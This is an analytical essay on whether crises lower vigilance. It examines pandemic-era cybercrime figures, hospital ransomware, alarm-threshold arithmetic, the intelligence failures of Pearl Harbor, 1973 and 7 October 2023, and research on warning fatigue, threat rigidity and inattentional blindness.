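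Cybercrime can rise because people are more exposed to it, even if no one becomes less careful. Police Professional's *‘Substantial’ rise in fraud and hacking during coronavirus pandemic* reports a 57 percent increase in online shopping fraud in England and Wales for the year to March 2021. If people made 50 percent more purchases online that year (a hypothetical figure), the risk per purchase would have risen by only about 5 percent. For the same reason, Buil-Gil and colleagues warn that their counts do not show a change in risk.

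Offenders' extra free time is a plausible cause of the rise in denial-of-service attacks, but more people were also playing games at home, which gave attackers more opponents to knock offline.

The case that security teams were distracted is the weakest of the three. Remote work did create openings. More than 40 percent of British workers did some work from home in April 2020, and CISA observed criminals scanning for known flaws in remote-working software. But new openings are a problem even for a fully attentive team. Detection times measure vigilance more directly, and in Mandiant's investigations the median time to discover an intruder fell from 56 days in 2019 to 24 days in the year to September 2020. Part of the fall came from a growing share of ransomware cases, in which attackers announce themselves, so it doesn't prove that defenders improved, but it does make a general collapse in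 vigilance unlikely.

### Hospitals

Averages across all organisations could hide a window of reduced vigilance in those under the most strain. Early on 13 March 2020, the day after the Czech government declared a state of emergency, a cyberattack forced the University Hospital in Brno to shut down its computer network. The hospital, which ran one of the country's main coronavirus testing laboratories, postponed operations and sent some urgent patients elsewhere.

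There is no public evidence that the attackers timed the Brno attack to exploit the epidemic, though the date looks like opportunism. Ransomware had already crippled another Czech hospital, in Benešov, in December 2019. Brno better illustrates how an attack does more harm when a hospital is already preparing for an epidemic.

Aspen Institute's *Going Viral* (2020) quotes Tonya Ugoretz of the FBI's cyber division on a "brief shining moment" when her colleagues hoped that criminals might consider it unacceptable to exploit the pandemic. In mid-March, several ransomware gangs told the news site BleepingComputer that they would spare hospitals. One of them, Maze, had already broken into a London company that runs medical trials, and within days of the promise it still published files it had stolen there.

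Ransomware attacks on hospitals continued through the year. In September an attack disrupted Universal Health Services, which runs about 400 hospitals and clinics. In late October American agencies warned of an imminent threat to hospitals. That same week the University of Vermont Medical Center lost access to its electronic records, and it went without them for most of a month. The trend began before the pandemic, though. Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota counted 43 ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers in 2016 and 91 in 2021.

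It is hard to prove that a cyberattack harmed a particular patient. In September 2020 ransomware closed the emergency department of the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after an ambulance had to take her to another city. German prosecutors investigated a possible homicide but could not establish that the delay had caused her death. The attackers seem to have hit the hospital by mistake. Their ransom note was addressed to the university, and they handed over the decryption key when police told them they had attacked a hospital.

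Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay got a clearer answer from a large number of patients by linking attacks to the records of Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. Normally, about 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital die there, but about 4 in 100 died among those already in hospital when an attack began. The researchers estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Their estimate combines pandemic attacks with earlier ones, so nobody can yet say how much deadlier an attack was in 2020.

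### After the emergency

Pandemic-themed attacks had passed their peak by the middle of March 2020 in most countries, though South Korea had a new peak in late May as ordinary life resumed. Crime reports stayed high for much longer. British fraud had returned to its forecast range by July, but the total for England and Wales in the year to March 2021 was 28 percent higher than the year before, and reports of personal hacking were up 55 percent. There were two more national lockdowns in that period.

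*Hands, face, cyber space*, from N8 PRP, a partnership of universities and police forces in northern England, covers police records in Northern Ireland from April 2015 to May 2021. Cybercrime and online consumer fraud stayed above their pre-pandemic levels throughout, with no sign of a return to them, while many offline crimes, including violence and theft from the person, went back to normal.

Internet crime complaints to the FBI did not fall back either. ASIS International's *FBI Logs 1 Million Internet Crime Complaints in 14 Months* reports an average of more than 2,000 a day from mid-March 2020 to mid-May 2021. Each annual total from 2021 to 2024 was between 800,000 and 881,000, higher than in 2020, even though WHO ended the global emergency in May 2023.

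Distraction is a poor explanation for a rise that outlasted the emergency, because a rise caused by distraction should have faded as defenders recovered. Better explanations are that people kept shopping and working online, and that online crime was already growing before the pandemic. The British cybercrime spike of spring 2020 did fade, but it was among individuals, who were also spending less time online by the summer.

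### Checking the next surge claim

1. Find out what the number counts. Blocked emails are attempts, complaints are crimes that somebody noticed, and neither is a count of successful break-ins.
2. If it covers only attacks that mention the crisis, ignore the growth rate and look for the total of all attacks.
3. Check whose data it is. A famous target, or a company that has gained customers, can see a surge that nobody else sees.
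4. Compare it with a forecast from several earlier years, and look again three months later.
5. Divide by the activity at risk, such as online purchases or remote logins.
6. Before blaming distracted defenders, look for a higher success rate or slower detection. If the publisher has neither, the claim is only about attempts.

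## Setting an alarm threshold: missed signals, false alarms and warning fatigue

A defender watching for attacks has to decide how much evidence justifies raising the alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, which cost money and may lead people to ignore later warnings, but it also means that more attacks come without warning. A crisis makes the choice harder even if nobody leaves their post, because troop movements, rumours and odd messages become more common whether or not an attack is coming.

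### Lost signals, fixed beliefs and deception

The best-known account of a missed warning is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her theory as saying that Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. Signals are indications of a real attack, and noise is information that looks similar but doesn't indicate one.

In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables. In one cable from September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in Pearl Harbor each ship lay. In hindsight this looked like preparation for bombing, but at the time Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and plenty of evidence pointed to an attack on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft, and the duty officer told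 them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers from California. An American destroyer had already attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance, but Admiral Kimmel, the fleet's commander, waited for confirmation because earlier submarine reports had been false.

Wohlstetter's account leaves some hope that better sorting would help. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, was more pessimistic. His 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* argued that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so improving the analysts' work would not prevent most major failures. The usual reforms either demand time that leaders don't have or create new problems while solving old ones. If analysts always report the worst case, for example, leaders face constant alarms and stop listening. Betts concluded that governments should reduce failures where they can and plan to survive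 them.

A rival view blames fixed beliefs, which governments could in principle change. Hanauer and Connell argue in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024) that most failures of strategic warning come from misreading the available intelligence and leaving assumptions unchallenged. Others emphasize deception by the enemy. Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that Germany deceived Stalin in 1941 by making its build-up look like pressure before an ultimatum, so that he was confident in a wrong conclusion rather than confused.

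These explanations predict different evidence. If noise hid the signals, nobody should have been able to put them together beforehand. If fixed beliefs were to blame, somebody should have understood the danger and warned superiors, who rejected the warning. If the enemy deceived the defender, the reassuring evidence should be traceable to the enemy. All three explanations can apply to the same attack.

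### The arithmetic of an alarm

Two numbers describe how well a warning system works. The hit rate, H, is the share of attacks that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of days without an attack on which the alarm goes off anyway. To know how far to trust an alarm, one also needs the base rate, p, which here is the share of days on which an attack comes:

chance that an alarm is right = pH ÷ (pH + (1 − p)F)

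Suppose an attack comes on 1 day in 1,000, and a warning system has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent (all the numbers are invented). Only 8 percent of its alarms are right, because quiet days far outnumber attack days. The table shows how a crisis could affect the system's performance over 10,000 days.

| | Normal times | Crisis triples false alarms | Crisis also raises attacks to 1 day in 100 |
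|---|---|---|---|
| Days with an attack | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| False alarms | 100 | 300 | 297 |
| Alarms that are right | 8% | 3% | 23% |

A crisis can make alarms more or less credible. If the hit rate stays the same, alarms become more credible when the odds of an attack rise by a larger factor than the false alarm rate does.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth raising. Let C be the loss from a false alarm and B the net benefit of a correct one. In normal times there are 11 false alarms for every correct one, so the alarms do more good than harm if B is more than 11 times C. If a crisis only adds noise, B has to be more than 33 times C, but if attacks also become more common, it only has to be more than 3.3 times C.

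The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a single piece of evidence. The defender should raise the alarm if:

(likelihood of the evidence if an attack is coming ÷ likelihood if it is not) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (C ÷ B)

If B is 100 times C and attacks come on 1 day in 1,000, evidence has to be about ten times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary day to justify an alarm. If attacks come on 1 day in 100, evidence that is equally likely on both kinds of day is enough. So a defender who believes that a crisis has made an attack ten times as likely should raise the alarm on evidence about a tenth as strong.

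Under pressure from false alarms, people may do the opposite and demand stronger evidence. If signals and noise follow bell curves of equal width, the usual textbook assumption, bringing the false-alarm rate in the example back from 3 percent to 1 percent would cut the hit rate from 90 to about 80 percent and so double the number of missed attacks. This would create a window of reduced vigilance even if every post were staffed and everyone were paying attention.

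The formula includes only two options, alarm and no alarm, but an analyst can also wait for more evidence, as *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes in revisiting Pearl Harbor. Whether to wait depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving, because waiting improves the evidence but leaves less time to respond. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that people tend not to act until they are certain the emergency is real, and by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

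### The warnings of 1973

In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official secretly working for Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt and Syria would attack in mid-May. Troop movements seemed to support his report. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the army on alert until August. During the alert, the army sped up the formation of new units and moved supplies nearer the fronts, but no attack came.

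Many writers on the war think this expensive false alarm made Israel complacent in October. It had made Zeira look like the better judge. But it may not have been an ordinary false alarm. Mohamed el-Gamasy, the Egyptian planner, had listed May among the possible dates for an attack, so Egypt may have postponed a real one. President Sadat, however, later described the May scare as a deliberate deception.

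The signs in autumn were stronger:

- On 13 September Israel shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft, and Syria then massed forces near the Golan Heights.
- On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly warned Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, that Syrian units were in position to attack.
- From 1 October Egypt gathered troops along the Suez Canal for what it called an exercise. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young Israeli intelligence officer, wrote two papers suggesting that the exercise was cover for war. His superior did not pass them on.
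- On 4 October the Soviet Union began to fly its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, and air photographs showed an exceptional build-up at the canal.

Israeli intelligence had a harmless explanation for most of this. It believed that the Egyptians were exercising, as they had before, and that the Syrians feared another Israeli strike after the air battle. Early on 6 October, Israel received Marwan's warning from London that war would begin that day. He expected the attack at sunset, but it came at about two in the afternoon, some ten hours after the message. The army had counted on about 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves.

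Hanauer and Connell write that the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, found that military intelligence had ample warning but clung to the *conceptzia* ("concept"), the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had a strong enough air force and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Hanauer and Connell add that Sadat wanted to force negotiations over Sinai and did not need a victory, but Israeli analysts could not see why Egypt would start a war it couldn't win.

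The concept explains more of the failure than complacency does. Zeira's department had also dismissed the danger in spring, so the spring alert cannot have caused its error in October. Elazar is a better candidate for warning fatigue, because he overrode Zeira in April but largely accepted his view in the first days of October. Yet on 5 October he put the regular army on its highest alert, and the next morning he asked for a full mobilisation and a pre-emptive strike. If the spring alert made him slower to respond, the effect lasted only a few days, though even that delay mattered.

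### The plan Israel had

At about 6.30 am on Saturday 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. About 5,000 attackers crossed the border, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israel had obtained the plan for such an attack years earlier.

Israeli intelligence called Hamas's plan "Jericho Wall". According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, it obtained a rough version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought that Hamas was using it to build up its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon. Some who read it in the year before the attack did not know about the 2018 version, so they could not see that Hamas had been developing the idea for years. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of the plan after the war began.

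The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, described a similar failure in its published findings. The agency had received the plan twice but never made it a reference threat, meaning a scenario that collectors and commanders prepare for. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that, as a result, nobody connected the plan with the weak signs that appeared from the summer of 2023. The army's Southern Command did have a worst-case scenario, but it involved about 70 attackers crossing in two places, according to Zitun in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. DW reports that military planners expected a ground attack from up to eight points, but Hamas used more than 60 routes.

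Several junior people drew the right conclusion. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant whom the inquiries call V., from the army's electronic intelligence unit, Unit 8200, warned senior officers that Hamas had rehearsed the plan and could carry it out on command. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." The soldiers who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, saw men with maps examining the fence and digging holes, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell report that one commander threatened an observer with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

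Zitun quotes one of the army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, as finding that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, even at the lowest level, and that Hamas had deceived Israel for years. This is hard to reconcile with V.'s emails. An expert committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and reported in November 2025. According to Israel National News, it concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence, and it credited the observers with spotting signs well before the war. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the committee rejected five of the inquiries, including the one on the night before the attack.

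The committee's account is more convincing because written warnings survive. But Hamas did deceive Israel. Its border riots that summer gave cover for placing explosives along the fence, and it kept the border quiet on the last Friday. The deception worked well partly because Israeli leaders already believed that Hamas preferred economic benefits and calm to war.

Roni Numa, another retired general, led a separate review of how the army had handled the plan. Speaking publicly about it in July 2026, he blamed reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). In a September essay, *50 years and one day* (2026), Milshtein, a former head of Palestinian affairs in military intelligence, named groupthink and contempt for the enemy as faults that recurred from 1973. No state commission has yet examined the political leadership. A bill to create one passed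 a preliminary reading by 65 votes to 50 on 25 November 2026 but must still pass three more readings, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

### The final night

The times below come from Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), Israel National News, and JNS's *Shin Bet dismissed Hamas SIM card warning hours before Oct. 7*.

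| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From the evening of 5 October | Hamas gradually activates 45 SIM cards, which connect phones to a mobile network |
| 1.00 am, 7 October | The Shin Bet reports emergency preparations by Hamas but also signs of restraint |
| 2.45 am | Security forces receive a report about dozens of SIM cards |
| About 3.00 am | The head of Southern Command, the Gaza Division's commander and Shin Bet officers confer by phone |
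| 3.03 am | The Shin Bet tells other agencies that the signs could point to an attack |
| 4.30 am | The Shin Bet's chief briefs his deputies, and a small team goes south |
| About 6.30 am | The attack begins |

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a plausible explanation for each of the five signs, usually that something similar had happened before. They attributed Hamas's preparations to fear, because leaks from a cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate the group's leaders. Israeli analysts had explained Syria's build-up in much the same way in 1973. Southern Command planned more aerial surveillance for the following day, but the signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert.

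The detection formula shows why it is a mistake to explain signs away one at a time. Suppose an attack comes on 1 day in 1,000, and each sign is three times as likely before an attack as on other days. One sign raises the chance of an attack to 0.3 percent. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 243, which raises the chance to about 20 percent. But these signs were probably not independent, since a frightened Hamas would have produced several at once, so 20 percent is too high. Officers who believed that fear explained the signs still had to ask how likely that was compared with an attack.

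The officers also relied on a precedent that may have misled them. The Shin Bet discounted the SIM cards because Hamas had activated about as many in the same period of 2022. According to Zitun, Hamas had planned an attack for the Jewish holidays that autumn but postponed it to get its elite force ready. If so, the 2022 activation may have been preparation for that attack. The dates are uncertain, though, because Ynetnews' account of the Numa review puts the near-attacks in the spring, around Passover and Independence Day.

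Intelligence officers were also reluctant to raise an alert because they feared that if troops visibly reacted, Hamas would realise what Israel could monitor. This increased the harm a false alarm could do, C, so they required more evidence before raising one. The inquiry concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources, and that an alert would probably have gone out if one person had seen all the information. Air force officers, for example, had orders to prepare two drones but knew only part of the reason.

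Lappin, in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, quotes the Turgeman committee's summary that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". The committee was probably right, though it had the benefit of hindsight. One would need to count the earlier nights on which as many signs appeared together to work out how many false alarms a lower threshold would have caused.

### Whether Israel was distracted

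The case looks like a window of reduced vigilance for three reasons: a holiday, troops sent elsewhere and a political crisis.

The Gaza Division was down to 671 soldiers on 7 October because of the Jewish holiday of Simchat Torah. The quiet border had encouraged commanders to take leave, and some who stayed brought their children to the base. When a heightened alert went out, brigade commanders had to return, but battalion commanders could stay on leave. The holiday weakened the response, but it does less to explain why officers had discounted the plan for over a year.

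The troop transfers are disputed. Hanauer and Connell write that on 5 October the army moved two commando companies, about 100 soldiers, from the Gaza border to the West Bank. JNS's *IDF did not divert troops to Judea and Samaria before Oct. 7* cites an army document showing that the West Bank reinforcements followed a quarterly schedule approved about two months earlier. Dawn quotes the army's spokesman as saying that the number of troops on routine border duty had not changed and that the army would investigate the decision about reserve forces. Both accounts can be right if the companies were a reserve and not part of the regular guard. A hundred soldiers would have added 15 percent to the holiday garrison. The longer trend mattered more. By Hanauer and Connell's count, the army doubled its West Bank presence from 13 to 26 battalions in October 2022 and had 35 there on the day of the attack,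 when only three battalions were at the Gaza border.

Israel's political crisis began in January 2023, when Benjamin Netanyahu's government announced plans to weaken the courts. Months of mass protests followed, and more than 10,000 reservists threatened to stop reporting for duty. Military intelligence warned Netanyahu that Israel's enemies considered the summer of 2023 a historic weak point for the country. The Shin Bet lists the impression of weakened social cohesion as one of three reasons for the timing of Hamas's attack, alongside Israeli conduct at the Al-Aqsa Mosque compound in Jerusalem and the treatment of Palestinian prisoners.

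But the plan was older than the crisis. DW reports that Hamas considered carrying it out in May 2021, and both accounts of the later near-attacks include a date in 2022. The crisis may have encouraged Hamas to attack in October 2023 and taken up ministers' time, but it does not explain the rejected warnings, because the officers who rejected V.'s emails were responsible for Gaza and were reading about Gaza. Halevi has since called the attack a preventable failure and denied any betrayal from within, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*.

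### Testing the cry-wolf effect

Warning fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect, occurs when people respond less strongly to warnings because earlier ones were false or too numerous. Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, tested it in the laboratory and reported the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, measured signs of fear such as their heart rate, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, they reacted less strongly. This shows that fear fades after a false alarm, but people who feel less afraid can still take shelter.

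About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false, so researchers can use them to study whether false alarms change behaviour. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. However, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's false alarms and what its residents did.

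The disagreement may come from what people know, since both surveys found that residents had little idea of their county's actual false-alarm ratio. It is unclear how a ratio they didn't know could have changed their minds. Places with many false alarms may also be harder to forecast for or have worse shelters, and a statistical model can only partly correct for these differences. False alarms probably do affect the public in some places, but only modestly.

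People who hear alarms all day have more chance to learn how often they are true. In experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, answering about a quarter when a quarter were true. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital, where 87 percent of alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the next response took. Fatigue or workload could explain this, since a nurse whose patient sets off many alarms may be busy at the bedside.

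Computer security teams face similar numbers of alerts, and the evidence of warning fatigue among them is mixed. Layman and Roden (2023) asked two groups to sort simulated intrusion alerts, of which 50 percent were false for one group and 86 percent for the other. The second group took 40 percent longer, and when its members called an alert real, they were right far less often. The higher share of false alerts could explain this lower accuracy without any fatigue. If both groups had recognised 80 percent of real alerts and wrongly accepted 20 percent of false ones, the second group's "real" verdicts would have been correct about half as often as the first group's, which is close to what happened. The share of real attacks caught did not differ significantly between the groups.

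The rarity of real attacks may be a bigger problem than false alarms. In Sawyer and Hancock (2018), volunteers processing emails missed a larger share of the malicious ones when these made up 1 percent of the total than when they made up 20 percent. If the same holds for professionals, a crisis that brings more real attacks could make each one easier to catch.

When setting a threshold, how much false alarms reduce response matters more than whether they reduce it at all. Suppose a lower threshold raises the hit rate from 80 to 90 percent, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of people who respond from 70 to 60 percent. The share of attacks that meet a response then falls from 56 to 54 percent. If the share of people who respond falls only to 68 percent, the share of attacks that meet a response rises to 61 percent.

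### Acting on weak evidence

A warning service can report a probability or a level instead of choosing between alarm and silence. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide when to treat roads against ice. The volunteers followed advice less when it had more false alarms, but adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing the false alarms did. Levels work less well if they never come down. The colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States used from 2002 to 2011 stayed at "elevated" or higher nationwide throughout, so it gave people little reason to change what they did from one month to the next. The system that replaced it avoided this by giving alerts an expiry date.

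A warning service should also work out why an alarm was not followed by an attack. A sensor may have malfunctioned, or the enemy may have been exercising. The enemy may also have postponed a real attack, as Hamas apparently did, or been deterred by the alert. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, points out that successful warnings can go unnoticed because a non-event attracts no attention. If analysts record postponed or deterred attacks as false alarms, they will underestimate the next warning. But the same reasoning can excuse any bad forecast, so they should look for evidence of postponement or deterrence before concluding that either occurred.

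Independent challenge has a mixed record. After 1973 Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view, and in September 2023 the army appointed "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of that month the teams largely agreed that Hamas was not seeking escalation, and their next report was not due until November. Betts had already called devil's advocacy a mixed blessing, and the detection formula may explain why. An officer whose job is to disagree will do so whether or not an attack is coming, so the disagreement is hardly evidence of one. V.'s unprompted dissent was stronger evidence, but V. had no way to make a senior commander answer it. A better rule would require commanders to reply in writing to a specific warning and say what evidence would change their minds.

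Even people who foresee a mistake can make it. In July 2022, according to Zitun, General Yaron Finkelman concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if Israel mistook its preparations for a drill or for a defence against an expected Israeli attack. By October 2023 he was head of Southern Command, and the journalist Ronen Bergman reports that he made those two assumptions in a phone call at 3 am. This is a reason to prefer measures that don't depend on anyone reading the evidence correctly.

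A measure is worth taking if the chance of an attack is greater than the measure's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. Suppose a full mobilisation costs 20 units and would prevent 200 units of damage. It is then worth taking only if the chance of attack is above 10 percent. In the example, the chance of attack after an alarm is that high only if attacks are more frequent during the crisis. Waking the troops and recalling officers might cost 1 unit and prevent 100 units of damage, which lowers the threshold to 1 percent, so even an alarm that is right 3 percent of the time justifies it. A quiet increase in readiness at the border posts in October 2023 would have been a measure of this kind.

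Some measures take little enough effort to use every day. Doron Avital, a former Israeli special forces commander, told Lappin that the army had neglected the dawn alert, in which soldiers at outposts get up before first light and man their positions. The attack came at about sunrise. A dawn alert would not have stopped 5,000 attackers, but more of the soldiers would have been awake and armed when the attack began. It requires no intelligence, reveals no sources and cannot produce a false alarm, although soldiers may stop taking it seriously after doing it every morning for years.

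## Keeping attention wide when an organization is under threat

An alarm threshold helps only if somebody looks at the evidence. During a crisis, people may stop looking at other subjects even if staffing is unchanged. The best-known explanation is the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which holds that people and organisations under threat take in less information, centralise control and fall back on habit.

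### The threat-rigidity hypothesis

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that threat affects individuals, groups and organisations in similar ways. A person under threat attends to fewer things and does whatever they have practised most. A group rallies behind its leader and plays down dissenting views. An organisation uses fewer channels of information and moves decisions up the hierarchy.

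Staw and colleagues ran no experiments of their own but built their hypothesis from earlier research, including laboratory studies of stress (mostly from the 1940s and 1950s), work on conformity in groups, and studies of organisations in crisis. Researchers in these fields used "threat" and "control" in slightly different senses, and Staw and colleagues admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Their extension of findings about frightened individuals to organisations such as ministries is therefore a proposal that others had to test.

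Staw and colleagues thought rigidity could help when a threat resembles earlier ones, because the old response is probably right, but could make things worse when the threat is new. A town that has flooded ten times can rely on its flood drill, but the drill may be useless against a chemical leak. A government in a crisis may face both kinds of threat at once. Its habits can suit a flood and still leave it open to someone who exploits the flood.

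The hypothesis applies mainly to groups that blame their troubles on an outside threat and expect to win. If members blame their own organisation's failings or expect to lose, it predicts more dissent and looser control instead. An assessor should therefore not expect a government that is losing a war to narrow in the same way as one confident of winning.

### Experiments on teams

Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, tested the hypothesis on 26 teams of three civilians. Each team planned an evacuation from hostile territory, using messages about roads, weather and rebels. Half of the teams believed that the oxygen in the room might fall to the level found at 6,000 metres, though nobody changed it. A physician had told them that such a drop could cause fainting and heart palpitations.

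The threatened teams discussed less, their leaders took more control, and their plans contained far more errors (a difference of about two standard deviations). They also opened fewer messages containing relevant information that was easy to overlook. This measure is the closest to vigilance, but its result is one of the weaker ones. Kamphuis tested only for a difference in the predicted direction. Under the stricter two-sided test, a gap that large or larger would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time.

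An older experiment contradicts the claim about control. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, had 78 students at a US Navy technical school judge which of two patterns contained more white. Each student then saw a partner's answer, which usually differed from their own, and made a final choice. Some thought their partner was a lieutenant, who outranked them, and others thought he was a seaman, whom they outranked. Half expected tear gas during the task.

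| | No threat | Expecting tear gas |
|---|---|---|
| Junior to partner: kept own answer | 57% | 41% |
| Senior to partner: kept own answer | 73% | 60% |

Juniors deferred more under threat, as the hypothesis predicts, but seniors also listened more. However, the patterns had no right answer and accepting a partner's guess takes no effort, so the experiment does not show that a leader under stress would look for a report on another subject.

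Influence does not always move to the leader either. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* studied 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power, and found that the expert was more likely to be the most influential member if competent. The evidence that threat makes people cling to their opinions supports the hypothesis better. Three studies in *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* found that group members who felt threatened by a disagreement held on to their first views more, and processed information with more bias, than those who felt challenged by it.

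In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of this literature and found that researchers often cite the theory without keeping to its assumptions or core arguments. They call for clearer accounts of which threats produce rigidity. Neither Kamphuis nor Driskell and Salas included an unrelated attack for participants to notice, which limits what their studies can show about vigilance.

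### Why losses may lead to gambles instead

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, seems to predict the opposite of rigidity, because it holds that people facing losses take more risks. In one of their questions, 92 percent of respondents preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses 3,200 on average. A losing government might therefore act recklessly. The political scientist Josh Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce this kind of risk-taking.

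The evidence on whether poor performance leads companies to take more or less risk is mixed. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found six earlier studies in which it had an effect. Four suggested that firms took more risk and two that they took less. They then followed 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. When profitability fell below a firm's own recent level, small firms expanded their factories less, while large firms expanded more or did not react.

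Their explanation is that managers focus on whichever is closer, the target they have missed or the point at which the firm would fail. A large firm can survive several bad years, so its managers try to win back what they have lost. The published estimates imply that the effect changes direction at about 1,600 employees for spending on machinery and between 4,000 and 7,000 for factory expansion as a whole. These figures are very rough because they come from only 11 firms.

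By this reasoning, a national government should behave like a large firm, since it will outlast most crises. But the prime minister and the head of an agency that has just failed may lose their jobs, so the people making the decisions may still behave as if survival were at stake.

Another way to reconcile the theories is to separate kinds of threat, as *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* does. Roughly, losing control of a situation should produce rigidity, and expecting a loss should produce risk-taking. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, suggest that an organisation in an ambiguous situation may show both, by taking substantive and symbolic actions that don't match. This argument is theoretical and flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour.

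De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, thinks the dispute persists because researchers study rare, risky decisions and neglect the conservative things people do every day. Prospect theory concerns what people choose, but threat rigidity also concerns what they notice before they choose, which matters for vigilance. A cabinet could take extreme risks on the main crisis while nobody in it reads about anything else, so bold decisions there are not evidence of wide attention.

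### Missing what is in plain view

People can miss obvious things without being under any threat. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999) showed volunteers a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. Across all versions, 46 percent of 192 viewers failed to notice. Viewers missed the intruder more often when the counting task was harder. Only 27 percent of those counting passes by the team in white saw the black gorilla, compared with 58 percent of those watching the team in black. This failure to see something unexpected while attending to something else is called inattentional blindness.

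Expertise gives limited protection. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths in lung scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last scan. Twenty missed it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

Radiologists can miss a serious abnormality as well as a gorilla in a lung, which has no medical meaning and which they were arguably right to filter out. Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists to search for lung growths in a scan that also contained a large breast tumour, and 66 percent missed the tumour. Among another 30 who were told to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3 percent missed it. The instruction seems to have mattered more than experience, which did not predict who missed the tumour.

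Governments have many watchers, but watchers given the same narrow instruction will tend to make the same mistakes. If five people each had a 46 percent chance of missing something and their mistakes were independent, all five would miss it about 2 percent of the time. At the radiologists' rate of 83 percent, all five would miss it about 40 percent of the time. A shared instruction makes the true chance higher in both cases. Giving two of the five a different instruction may do more good than adding a sixth person.

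The gorilla experiments are less informative about what happens after someone has noticed a threat. The gorilla walks past once, whereas preparations for an attack can last for weeks, and people can report them in writing. In Israel in 2023, border observers saw the preparations and reported them, but their superiors dismissed the reports, a failure of judgement that no gorilla experiment reproduces.

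### How far one crisis pushes others aside

Disaster relief provides some of the best evidence on governments' attention. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) studied the American response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news. A disaster during the Olympic Games needed about three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

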